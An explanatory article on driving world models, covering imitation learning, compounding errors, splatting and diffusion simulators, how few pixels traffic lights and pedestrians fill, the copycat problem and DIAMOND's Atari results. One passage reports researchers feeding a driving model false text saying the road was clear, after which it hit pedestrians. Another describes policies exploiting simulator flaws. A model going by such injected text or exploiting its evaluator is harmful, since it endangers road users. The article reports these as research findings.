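# World models for autonomous driving and the simulation of small, rare visual details

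## How a driving policy learns inside a generated world

A world model for driving is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. Companies and university groups use these models as simulators. The driving system chooses an action, the world model generates the camera images that would follow, and the driving system uses those images to choose its next action. The driving system can therefore encounter scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to collect on the road. Much of the argument about these models concerns small visual details. A traffic light eighty metres away fills only a few pixels of a wide-angle image, yet its colour determines whether the car should stop, and a generated street can look convincing even when that colour is wrong. The harm from such an error depends on how the driving system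 learns.

### Copying human drivers

A driving policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor input into steering and speed. Most commercial systems still put hand-written driving rules on top of a perception network. An end-to-end policy has no such rules and goes straight from camera images to a driving decision. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the last two seconds of video to choose a turning curvature and an acceleration. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a wider move from such direct control outputs to planned trajectories, which are paths for the next few seconds that a conventional controller then follows.

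Most of these policies learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers, then adjust the network until its output for each recorded image matches what the human did. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate training example. It is still the dominant approach, according to the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*.

Each output of a driving policy affects what the car sees next. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide and the policy leaves its heading one degree off, the car drifts sideways by about 26 centimetres every second, and a wheel touches the lane line after roughly three seconds. A human would have corrected long before that, so the recordings of human driving contain almost no images from that position at that angle. The policy now has to extrapolate, so its next output is more likely to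 be wrong than its last, and the car moves further from anything in the data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this compounding of errors. Suppose a policy drives for T steps and errs with probability ε at each step when it sees what the human saw. If errors stayed isolated, the expected number would be about Tε. But one error can cause errors at every later step, so the expected number can reach T²ε. For example, a policy that decides five times a second takes 100 steps in a 20-second drive. If ε is 0.001, the expected number of errors per drive is 0.1 if they stay isolated and up to 10 if they compound.

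That is a worst case, and later theoretical results are both more and less optimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that training with the logarithmic loss instead can remove the error's dependence on the length of the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply that such guarantees require a policy to reproduce the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is feasible for chess moves but not for a steering angle. They proved that for smooth, deterministic policies with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle by itself after a small disturbance. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this problem, and in their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better.

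Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on a human player's laps to steer a kart in a video game. Extra laps did not improve its driving, because nearly all the laps were alike and none showed how to get back from the edge of the track. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone with a large archive of good driving. Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive, asks the expert what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

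### Open and closed loop

DAgger needs a place where the policy can make its own mistakes. Researchers call a test or training run closed loop when the policy's actions change what it sees next, and open loop when they do not. Comparing a policy's plan with a recorded human drive is open loop, because the next image comes from the recording no matter how bad the plan is.

Current driving models are much better at planning a turn from a recorded frame than at driving it. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on 269 junction turns in three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that mainly grades a four-second plan made from a recorded frame, the four models with a score planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. When the six models had to drive the turns in the simulators, they passed 36 per cent on average, while a replay of the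 human drive passed 88 to 100 per cent. In detailed tests of three models, rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference.

The same team then retrained part of an open-source lane-keeping model. Further training on recorded drives raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, more than half of the total gain, and closed-loop practice with DAgger then raised it to 76 per cent.

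Simulation is of interest because practice of this kind on public roads would be slow, expensive and dangerous. Road testing also yields few examples of rare safety-critical events, as *ZYT-World* (2026) points out.

### Built, reconstructed and generated roads

The oldest kind of simulator is built by hand. In CARLA, an open-source example, artists and engineers have modelled streets, cars and traffic much as they would for a video game. CARLA easily supports closed-loop driving, but its images often differ from real camera data, as *Point as Skeleton* (2026) observes, and its traffic follows a limited set of hand-written behaviours.

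Reconstruction instead starts from a recorded drive and works out what a camera would have seen from a slightly different place. One simple method estimates the distance of every pixel and moves the resulting points to where they would appear in the new view. Goff and colleagues found that this typically works for displacements of less than 4 metres. Beyond that the artefacts become too strong, and at night the lighting becomes wrong at much smaller displacements. They also found that, because the artefacts grow with distance from the recorded path, the policy learned to use them as a cue to the correct action, a cue it would not have on a real road.

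3D Gaussian splatting is the more capable method now in wide use. It represents a street as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until their projection reproduces the recorded images. A computer can then draw the scene from new viewpoints in real time, and it looks like the actual street because the blobs were fitted to real images. Developers use such scenes to train driving policies as well as to test them. *RAD* (2025) presents a policy trained in them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

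Splatting breaks down when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) reports semi-transparent blobs floating in the air, missing pieces of background, and moving people or vehicles smeared across frames. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes reconstruction as hard to extend beyond the "captured corridor", and Waymo (2026) reports visual breakdowns for the same reason in the announcement of its own generative simulator. All three sources come from developers of generative alternatives, but the limitation is geometric, because a recording has no data on surfaces the cameras never captured, such as the far side of a parked van.

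A generative world model does not depend on recorded views in this way. It has learned what streets tend to look like from many hours of driving video, and it fills in the far side of the van with something plausible. It can also show a cyclist braking because the ego vehicle (the car that the policy controls) cut in, which a replay cannot. But the result is only plausible. A reconstruction at least shows the traffic light that a camera recorded at the corner, while a generator may put a different one there. Some developers combine the methods. BoschDreams-7V and OmniDreams both adapt their generators to clean up the damaged images that splatting produces.

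### What a world model predicts

In symbols, a world model is an estimate of

p(next observation | past observations, past actions),

where the bar means "given". The estimate is a probability distribution because the same past can have several continuations: the pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait. It depends on the whole past, and not just on the latest image, because driving is partially observable. A cyclist who has just passed behind a bus is still there, though no camera shows her, and a model that used only the current frame would have no reason to bring her out on the other side. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write this as a further step in which the model infers a hidden state of the world from the history and predicts from that state.

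Implementations differ in what they treat as an action. Goff and colleagues give their world model the car's position and orientation at each moment, and use a separate vehicle model to compute how a steering command moves the car. They can therefore simulate a slower steering response or a side wind without retraining the world model.

The idea of a controller with an attached predictor goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990. Its modern form comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. In one of their experiments a player has to dodge fireballs in a simple shooting game, and the procedure ran as follows:

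1. A random policy played 10,000 rollouts in the real game. A rollout is a sequence generated step by step, each step building on the ones before.
2. One network learned to compress every frame into 64 numbers.
3. Another network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the past and the chosen action.
4. A tiny policy with 1,088 parameters trained entirely inside those predictions.
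5. The researchers put the policy back into the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average. A score of 750 counts as solving the task.

Training failed in this experiment when the predictor used too little randomness. At a low setting, its monsters never fired, and a policy trained there scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random. A policy trained to score highly tends to exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber made this harder by raising the randomness, which also made the model somewhat less realistic.

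One pass was enough for a simple game, but they proposed repeating the cycle for harder tasks. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) describes the repeated form as standard: collect data with the current policy in the real environment, fit the world model to all the data collected so far, train the policy inside the model, and repeat. Driving projects often depart from this because their recordings come from human drivers. comma.ai, the driver-assistance company where Goff and colleagues work, has trained a deployed policy inside a model fitted to such recordings. The gap in the human data then reappears in the simulator. When the team commanded a sideways deviation of half a metre, their world model showed the car moving sideways by less than that.

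### Inside the generator

A second of video contains millions of numbers, most of them redundant. World models therefore usually begin with a tokenizer, a network that compresses images into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent, and can reconstruct an approximate image from it. Goff and colleagues use a tokenizer that shrinks an image eightfold in each direction and keeps four values at every remaining position. This reduces an image of 128 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, from 98,304 numbers to 2,048.

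Latents may be continuous, as in that example, or discrete, in which case the tokenizer represents the image with codes from a fixed list. Discrete codes help stop errors from building up over a long rollout, since a slightly wrong prediction can still map to a valid code. Alonso and colleagues warn that discrete codes may also discard information the policy needs. Using more codes reduces the loss but requires more computation. Their own model works on pixels, without a tokenizer.

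World models now very often use a diffusion model to produce the next frame. In training, the developer adds random noise to a real next frame, or to its latent, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to recover the clean version from the noisy one, together with the past frames and actions. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same past can lead to different futures.

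Flow matching is a close relative. In the variant that Goff and colleagues use, a noisy sample lies on a straight line between the clean frame and pure noise:

noisy sample = (1 − τ) × frame + τ × noise, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network learns the direction of the line from noise to frame, and generation follows that direction in 15 equal steps. In both methods, the training loss is the squared error averaged over all the numbers in the frame or latent, so each region's weight in the loss is proportional to its size.

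Conditioning is any extra input that steers what a world model generates. OmniDreams, for example, receives a starting image, a text description of weather and lighting, a memory of the frames it has generated, and a schematic drawing of the scene that shows lane lines, traffic signals, signs, and boxes for other road users. A user can turn day into night by changing the text, or move a car by moving its box.

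In a closed loop, the policy sends its planned path to a simulation program, which updates the positions of all vehicles, redraws the schematic and passes it to the generator. The single-camera version of OmniDreams returns eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video, during which the car can't change its plan. Each new batch builds on earlier generated frames, so errors compound in the generator too. NVIDIA's developers measured the statistical distance between generated and real video over 20-second rollouts. It was nearly three times as large in the last five seconds as in the first five, even after training aimed at long rollouts.

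### Training a policy and testing one

A driving policy trained in a generated world learns from what happens to it there. NVIDIA's AlpaGym software, for example, adjusts driving models by reinforcement learning on the consequences of their simulated actions. An occasional odd scene may do little damage because the policy sees a great many scenes, but it will learn to rely on a consistent flaw, as Ha and Schmidhuber's policy learned to rely on monsters that never fired.

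In testing, the policy stays fixed and the simulator is used to judge it. *DreamTest* (2026), a study of testing trained agents inside learned models, treats this as a separate capability. The model must generate an episode from a chosen starting configuration and show whether the agent would fail. A single wrong detail can reverse the result. If the generator turns a red light green halfway through the car's approach, a policy that correctly drives on may be penalized for running a red light, and one that ignores traffic lights may pass.

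## Why a few pixels can decide what a car should do

When a traffic light turns from red to green, only a handful of pixels change in a camera image of the junction, but the right action changes from stopping to driving on. Replacing a clear sky with an overcast one may alter a third of the image, and the car should still do the same thing.

A detail in an image is decision-relevant if changing it could change the right driving action, however few pixels it fills. Formally, let a*(x) be the right action for an image x. A region of x is decision-relevant if some realistic replacement of its contents gives an image x′ for which a*(x′) differs from a*(x). Relevance also depends on the rest of the scene. For example, a red lamp for the left-turn lane is irrelevant to a car going straight on, and a pedestrian at the kerb matters more than one behind a fence.

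The definition refers to what the car should do, which may differ from what a given policy does. Current policies sometimes ignore details that should stop the car or change their plans because of details that should make no difference.

### Pixels and stopping distances

This example is illustrative, with an assumed camera and assumed braking. The image is 960 pixels wide and 448 high, and it covers 60 degrees from left to right. The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle:

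480 / tan 30° ≈ 831.

An object of height h at distance d is then 831 × h / d pixels tall. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 100 metres away, is about 14 pixels tall and 4 wide. That is 59 of the image's 430,080 pixels, or 0.014 per cent. A traffic-light lamp 20 centimetres across is less than 2 pixels wide at the same distance.

The car must begin to react no later than its stopping distance, which is

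v × t + v² / (2b),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 3 m/s², stopping takes about 46 metres from 50 km/h and 156 metres from 100 km/h.

| Distance | Pedestrian, height × width | Share of image | Lamp diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 71 × 21 pixels | 0.34% | 8.3 pixels |
| 46 m (stopping from 50 km/h) | 31 × 9 pixels | 0.064% | 3.6 pixels |
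| 100 m | 14 × 4 pixels | 0.014% | 1.7 pixels |
| 156 m (stopping from 100 km/h) | 9 × 3 pixels | 0.006% | 1.1 pixels |

The number of pixels a pedestrian covers falls with the square of the distance, and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h therefore means the pedestrian covers less than a tenth as many pixels when the car must decide whether to brake. Braking twice as hard at 100 km/h shortens the stopping distance to about 92 metres, but the pedestrian is still only 15 pixels tall at that distance.

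A longer lens or a sharper sensor gives each object more pixels, and some cars carry an extra narrow-angle camera. But policies often work on reduced images. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses front-camera images of 480 by 960 pixels, close to the size assumed here. If a tokenizer shrinks such an image eightfold, as comma.ai's does, the lamp at 100 metres covers only a fraction of one position in the latent.

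Even after a system finds a traffic light, it can misjudge the colour. The dataset *AnchorReasoning* (2026) isolated the pixels of each light and applied a fixed rule for hue and brightness. In a check on 11,318 lights, the rule was highly reliable for red and green. On two of the test sets, however, it found only 42 and 59 per cent of the yellow lights, which require the driver to judge whether there is still room to stop. A looser rule found more yellow lights but also labelled many red ones yellow.

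### Recognising things at a distance

*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models small enough to run on a car's computer. The models answered simple questions about traffic scenes, such as whether anyone was crossing the road or what colour the light was, with the object between 5 and 50 metres away. The best model answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, against about 85 per cent for a group of 23 people. On several questions, the models' accuracy fell almost in a straight line with distance, while people remained good at spotting pedestrians and naming the light's colour in the simulated images. The models date from early 2025, and the test covered only perception, not driving.

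*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action driving models, which write a short piece of reasoning about the scene and also output a path. The tests placed one important object on an otherwise empty road in CARLA and recorded how often each model's text mentioned it. When the object was more than 20 metres away, the text mentioned a stopped car blocking the lane in more than 99 per cent of steps, a pedestrian in the lane in 39 to 76 per cent, and a red light in 24 to 37 per cent.

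Some of these omissions may be reasonable, since a distant light does not yet require any action. But at the tests' top speed of 8.5 m/s, the formula above gives a stopping distance of about 20 metres, so a car should already be braking when the red light is 10 to 20 metres away. In that range, the output of two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model mentioned the light in only 51 per cent of steps. Output from the third model, ORION, mentioned it in every step but gave the wrong colour in about a fifth of them. Within 10 metres, ORION's output gave the wrong colour nearly half the time.

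A model's text may have little to do with its driving, so Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the text and watched what the car did. One text made ORION brake, and it had the same effect when its words were shuffled, which suggests that the meaning hardly mattered. The newer Alpamayo model did respond to meaning. When the researchers repeatedly told it, falsely, that the road was clear and it should accelerate, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. Without the false text, it had always stopped for both. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Four trials per condition is very few, and Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads, so it probably recognised objects less well in CARLA's simulated images.

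*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between text and action. In four models, including the same two versions of Alpamayo, changing the meaning of the text moved the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. A model's written explanation that it is stopping for a red light is therefore poor evidence that the light caused the stop.

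### Changing only the light or the pedestrian

A better test is to edit one detail in a recorded image, keep every other input fixed, and compare the plans made before and after the edit. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a small single-camera policy in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They used an image-editing model to turn 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and to add a pedestrian to 145 scenes. In one example, turning the light red changed the plan from driving forward to a full stop. In another, adding a clearly visible stop sign shortened the planned path only slightly.

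The researchers also looked for internal features that responded to the edits, and then amplified them. For edits that should make the car stop, braking changed in the matching direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with about half by chance. The link between detecting such a detail and acting on it therefore existed but was weak. In one failed case, the editing tool warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

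Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six released policies with the opposite edit. They erased a pedestrian from real images and filled in the background. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones, so the removal mostly worked. They also made a version of each image that kept the pedestrian but had darker, bluish, noisier colours, as if at night.

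For one dataset, the researchers fed the policies speeds of 4 and 8 m/s and selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a metre of that person. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if the visible pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 cases (1.9 per cent) qualified.

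On a second dataset, where most of the pedestrians were 5 to 12 metres away, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as changing the colours did. The team scored how much safer a plan became because the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, and the recorded human drives scored 0.57.

Small size can't explain this result, because a person 8 metres away would be about 177 pixels tall in the example camera. The tests were open loop, so a moving car would have had later frames and more chances to brake, and one of the policies had trained only in simulation. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that policies fail only because the important object is tiny. It also means that we can't use these policies' lack of response to a pedestrian to decide whether a simulator may leave one out.

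The most direct evidence for simulator builders comes from *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), which presents a closed-loop world model that can switch other vehicles' brake lights and turn signals on and off. Its developers ran 288 scenarios with and without these lights, keeping all other settings the same. Although the edit alters less than 0.2 per cent of a vehicle's body, it changed the ego vehicle's behaviour in about a quarter of the long-tail (rare and difficult) scenarios.

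This looks like the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found, but the two tests used different standards. They counted only useful avoidance in a single plan. The world-model test counted any changed behaviour over a closed-loop run, in which a small early difference can grow. Neither standard is wrong, but the second can also count changes that make the driving worse.

A driving policy that correctly identifies a light's colour may still fail to obey it. Sudhakar and colleagues took a policy trained on real driving logs and trained it to also predict the state of the relevant light and the position of the stop line. They also gave more weight to examples of braking and setting off. The policy's prediction of the light's colour matched that of the car's existing perception system in 93.7 per cent of cases. Yet the share of red-light cases in which the planned path crossed the stop line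 when the human driver had stayed behind it fell only from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent. The team gives no error ranges, so even the half-point improvement is uncertain.

### The copycat problem

A policy trained to imitate human drivers can score well without looking at the traffic light. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and decides five times a second what to do. A policy that repeats its previous action matches the human driver in 149 of the 150 decisions. It misses only the decision to start when the light turns green, so on a real road it would never set off. If the same policy approached a red light at speed, it would not slow down. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a recorded wait at a red light to make this point. Researchers call this failure the copycat problem, or sometimes the inertia problem.

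A policy can learn to copy the previous action, a(t−1), when it receives several past images along with the current one, because the past images show how the car has been moving. Drivers change what they are doing slowly, so a(t−1) is nearly always a good guess for the recorded action a(t), and it is much easier to extract than the colour of a lamp a few pixels wide.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much actions change from one step to the next in a 100-hour driving dataset from CARLA. Steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, and the squared change between consecutive actions was below 0.001 in 68.8 per cent of steps and 0.1 or more in 9 per cent. A copycat policy has a low error on held-out recordings as well as on its training data, so the usual check for overfitting does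 not reveal it.

To test for copying, they took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep driving, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still, though the scene ahead was unchanged and contained no reason to stop. An ordinary imitator switched to stopping in 41 per cent of cases. Some of the change may be confusion, because the altered history is an unnatural input, but a switch to stopping is what copying would produce.

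Leaving out past images is a poor fix, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. In dense simulated traffic, the single-image policy completed 13 of 100 routes, compared with 34 for the policy with past images. Chuang and colleagues instead trained a separate part of the network to predict the change in action, a(t) − a(t−1), from the past images. Repeating the last action means predicting zero change, which is wrong whenever the human driver did something new. The main policy then combined what this part had learned with the current image.

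With this method the policy completed 52 routes, and the share of cases that switched to stopping fell to 16 per cent. Its behaviour changed most clearly at traffic lights. The ordinary imitator crossed junctions on green 31 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a version that gave more weight to moments of sudden change and 66 per cent for the new method, which is still far from reliable.

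The problem persists in newer networks. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes other remedies, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and its developers still treat copying as one of two main obstacles. In such data, a car's future speed can mostly be predicted by extrapolating its current speed, but a policy that learns to do this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The developers therefore first train the network to interpret images without knowing the car's speed, and then connect a planner that receives the speed.

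Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through a current driving policy with different combinations of route instruction and past motion, and measured what made its internal state vary. The image alone accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, the past motion for 24 per cent and the route instruction for 26 per cent. Combinations that involved the image added another 18.5 per cent. These shares do not measure how well the policy obeys lights. Red lights appear in a minority of scenes, so a policy could respond to them perfectly even if they accounted for very little of the total variation.

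In a queue, a policy can also match the human driver without detecting the traffic light, by following the car ahead, which usually brakes for the same light. This fails when the ego vehicle is first at the line or the car ahead goes through on yellow. Sudden actions are rare in the recordings. Sudhakar and colleagues found hard braking in about 1.5 per cent of frames and setting off from rest in about 2.8 per cent, so these actions have little effect on an error averaged over all frames.

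Copying makes sensitivity tests of a simulator misleading. A policy that ignores the lamp drives the same way whether or not the generator draws the lamp correctly, so a bad simulator can look accurate. Training on images with wrongly drawn lamps could make the habit worse, because an unreliable lamp colour doesn't help predict the right action.

### Lidar, maps and broadcast signals

One objection is that a car doesn't have to depend on a few camera pixels. It can carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and store a detailed map. Traffic lights could also broadcast their state by radio.

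Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for using several sensor types. Lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo also uses its high-definition map as a "prior", a set of expectations that the car combines with its sensor data. The company's record shows that this combination can work at scale, but not that cameras alone would fail, because the post doesn't test the system without the other sensors. Waymo also has a commercial interest in whether cameras are enough.

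Lidar helps most with the pedestrian. It measures distance directly, works in the dark and can distinguish a person from a poster of one. But few of its beams hit a distant pedestrian. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, again an assumed figure, they are about 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and the pedestrian in the example reflects about seven of them.

Yang and colleagues' test included one policy that reads lidar as well as camera images. It planned to drive 8 per cent slower under the night-style colours, while three of the camera-only policies planned to drive 12 to 37 per cent faster. The lidar policy also had the highest score for responding to pedestrians, but that score was only 0.10. Because the test included only one lidar policy, other differences in design could account for both results.

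Lidar is almost no help with the traffic light, because a lamp has the same shape whether it is lit or not. A map is more useful because it can store where each lamp hangs and which lane it governs. The car can then find the lamp much more easily and examine that part of the image at full resolution. But the map does not record whether the light is currently red, so the car must still get that from the camera.

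A broadcast would supply the light's missing state at junctions with the equipment, but a car that has to drive everywhere would still need to read the lamp at other junctions and whenever the broadcast failed. A policy may also fail to use the light's state even when it receives clean information about it.

*DriveZero* (2026) includes a test close to this ideal case on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates planners on recorded city drives. The policy received the state of the traffic light as a label on each piece of the map, so it had no pixels to interpret. Adding this label improved the benchmark score in all six settings. A policy with the label still ran red lights at a rate of 3.88 per cent in scenes where the human driver had complied. Adding a training reward for obeying red lights cut the rate to 2.03 per cent, but all six scores fell because nuPlan's score does not count red-light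 violations.

Much of what a driver needs to see is neither marked on a map nor sent by a transmitter, such as the brake lights and turn signals in *Making the World React Realistically*. Waymo cites another example, a police officer's hand signals at a collision, as a reason to use vision-language models.

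## The view that a world model must draw small details faithfully

The argument that a driving simulator must get small details right comes from research on video games. In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Alonso and colleagues warned that discrete codes can lose visual details, and applied this to autonomous vehicles, where "a traffic light or a pedestrian in the distance" may change what an agent should do. If the codes leave out the traffic light, a policy trained inside the model cannot learn from it.

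DIAMOND is an agent that avoids discrete codes by learning inside a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. The DIAMOND paper claims that losing small details makes a policy worse and that discrete codes lose those details. Later work supports the first claim much better than the second.

### What a discrete code can leave out

The DIAMOND paper mainly compares its agent with IRIS, an earlier agent from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* by Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), who all worked on DIAMOND too. The IRIS tokenizer turns a frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 vectors and replaces each with the nearest one from a learned list of 512. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the next frame's 16 entries from that list, one at a time. A decoder turns them into an image, which the policy uses to choose its action.

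IRIS describes each frame with 16 codes, each chosen from 512 options. Each code carries 9 bits, so a frame takes 144 bits, compared with 98,304 uncompressed. Atari screens are repetitive enough for this to work in many games, but in *Alien*, which has many possible screen layouts, the tokenizer often erased the player, switched colours and put rewards in the wrong place. With 64 codes per frame, it reproduced the player, colours and rewards correctly.

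Micheli and colleagues then trained the same agent with 64 codes in three games. Its score rose from 854 to 1,890 in *Asterix* and from 53 to 283 in *Bank Heist*, but only from 420 to 570 in *Alien*, where a human player scores about 7,100. They concluded that *Alien* is hard to learn even from accurate images. This small experiment is a better controlled test of the argument about details than the later comparison between IRIS and DIAMOND, because it changed little besides the number of codes. However, in a later test on three-dimensional scenes, IRIS generated frames 2.8 times more slowly with 64 codes than with 16.

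### Generating a frame from noise

DIAMOND's diffusion model generates each frame from the last four frames and actions. Let x be the true next frame, x_σ the same frame with random noise of strength σ added, and h the history of frames and actions. Training adjusts a denoiser D to minimise

L = E ‖D(x_σ, σ, h) − x‖²,

where the double bars stand for the squared difference summed over all pixels, and E for the average over recorded moments and noise levels. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. The policy learns from generated sequences of 15 steps.

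The network must run again for each step of removing noise from a new frame, and training a policy takes millions of frames. Early diffusion models for still images used hundreds of steps or even a thousand, which would be far too slow for training a policy. But with too few steps, each frame comes out slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate over a rollout.

How badly errors accumulate depends on what the network predicts. In denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM), the older and more common formulation, the network predicts the noise. When the input is almost entirely noise, the network can do this well by copying its input, so it learns little about the frame underneath. Generation starts from such an input, so the first step is poor.

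DIAMOND instead uses EDM, a formulation by Tero Karras and colleagues, which builds the denoised frame from two parts:

D = c_skip × x_σ + c_out × F.

F is the network's output, and the two weights depend on the noise level:

c_skip = s² / (s² + σ²) and c_out = σs / √(s² + σ²),

where s is the typical spread of pixel values, set to 0.5. When σ is 5, c_skip is about 0.01, so the noisy input contributes almost nothing and the network has to produce the clean frame from the history. When σ is 0.05, c_skip is about 0.99, and the network only has to supply a small correction for the remaining noise. Copying the input is therefore never a good solution.

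The formulas also show why a single step can be enough. To recover a frame from a noise prediction, you subtract σ times the prediction, so at σ = 5 any error in the network's output is multiplied by five. EDM instead multiplies the output by c_out, which never exceeds 0.5.

Alonso and colleagues trained both versions with the same network on the same 100,000 frames of *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. In rollouts of 1,000 frames, the DDPM version's images became unrecognisable, and sooner when it used fewer steps, while the EDM version stayed stable even with one step. Over 400 test sequences, DDPM with ten steps drifted further from the real game than EDM with one.

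### Averaging a red light and a green one

A stable image can still be blurred. In *Boxing*, the policy controls the white player, so the world model is given that player's next action but must predict the black player's. With one denoising step, the white player was sharp, but the black player was blurred across several possible positions.

The squared error causes this. Suppose a pixel will be bright (1) with probability p and dark (0) otherwise. A prediction g then has an expected squared error of

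p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g²,

which is smallest when g = p. If both outcomes are equally likely, predicting a half gives an error of 0.25, while committing to either outcome gives 0.5. The best single prediction is thus the average of the possible frames, even if that average never occurs.

If a traffic light comes into view from behind a lorry and is equally likely to be red or green, a one-step model would draw both lamps half lit. If the light is so far away that both lamps fall within one pixel, the average of pure red and pure green is a dull yellow, which has a different meaning on the road. A policy trained on such images would have to learn how to respond to a signal that never appears at real junctions.

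Taking several denoising steps prevents blur because the model can settle on one outcome. The first step removes only part of the noise, and the resulting image happens to resemble one outcome slightly more than the other. The next prediction starts from that image, so it moves closer to the same outcome. In *Boxing*, three steps were enough to produce a sharp black player, and the team used three throughout.

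When a world model draws a traffic light sharply, the light's colour is only plausible, because the model samples it at random. This is fine for training if the model samples each colour about as often as it appears at real junctions and keeps it the same as the car approaches. DIAMOND would have difficulty keeping the colour the same, because its four frames of memory cover only about a quarter of a second of play. If a lorry hid the light for longer than that, the model would have to sample the colour again.

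The team also trained policies with one step instead of three in DIAMOND's ten best games. The *Boxing* score fell from 87 to 42, as expected. The *Breakout* score fell from 133 to 51 even though its one-step images had looked fine, and the *Asterix* score rose from 3,699 to 6,687. The one-step scores come from a single training run per game, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the *Breakout* result is a reason not to judge a simulator by how its images look or by their average pixel error.

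### DIAMOND's scores

The main experiment used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent may take only 100,000 actions in each real game, about two hours of play. Alonso and colleagues trained DIAMOND from scratch five times per game. They report human-normalised scores,

(agent − random) / (human − random),

so that 0 is the score of random play and 1 that of a human player. The other agents in the table also learn entirely inside a world model, and all three use discrete latents.

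| | DIAMOND | STORM | DreamerV3 | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, human-normalised | 1.46 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.641 | 0.636 | 0.497 | 0.501 |
| *Asterix* | 3,699 | 1,028 | 932 | 854 |
| *Breakout* | 133 | 16 | 31 | 84 |
| *Road Runner* | 20,673 | 17,564 | 15,565 | 9,615 |
| *Bank Heist* | 20 | 641 | 649 | 53 |
| *Battle Zone* | 4,702 | 13,540 | 12,250 | 13,074 |
| *Hero* | 5,622 | 11,044 | 11,161 | 7,037 |

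DIAMOND's mean score was the best so far for an agent of this kind. To explain this result, the team trained the DIAMOND and IRIS world models on the same recorded games and compared the frames they generated. In *Asterix*, where the player collects rewards and avoids enemies, IRIS drew an enemy that became a reward in the next frame, then an enemy again, then a reward. In *Breakout*, its bricks and score were inconsistent from frame to frame, as were the small blue dots on the road that serve as rewards in *Road Runner*. The DIAMOND frames had none of these errors.

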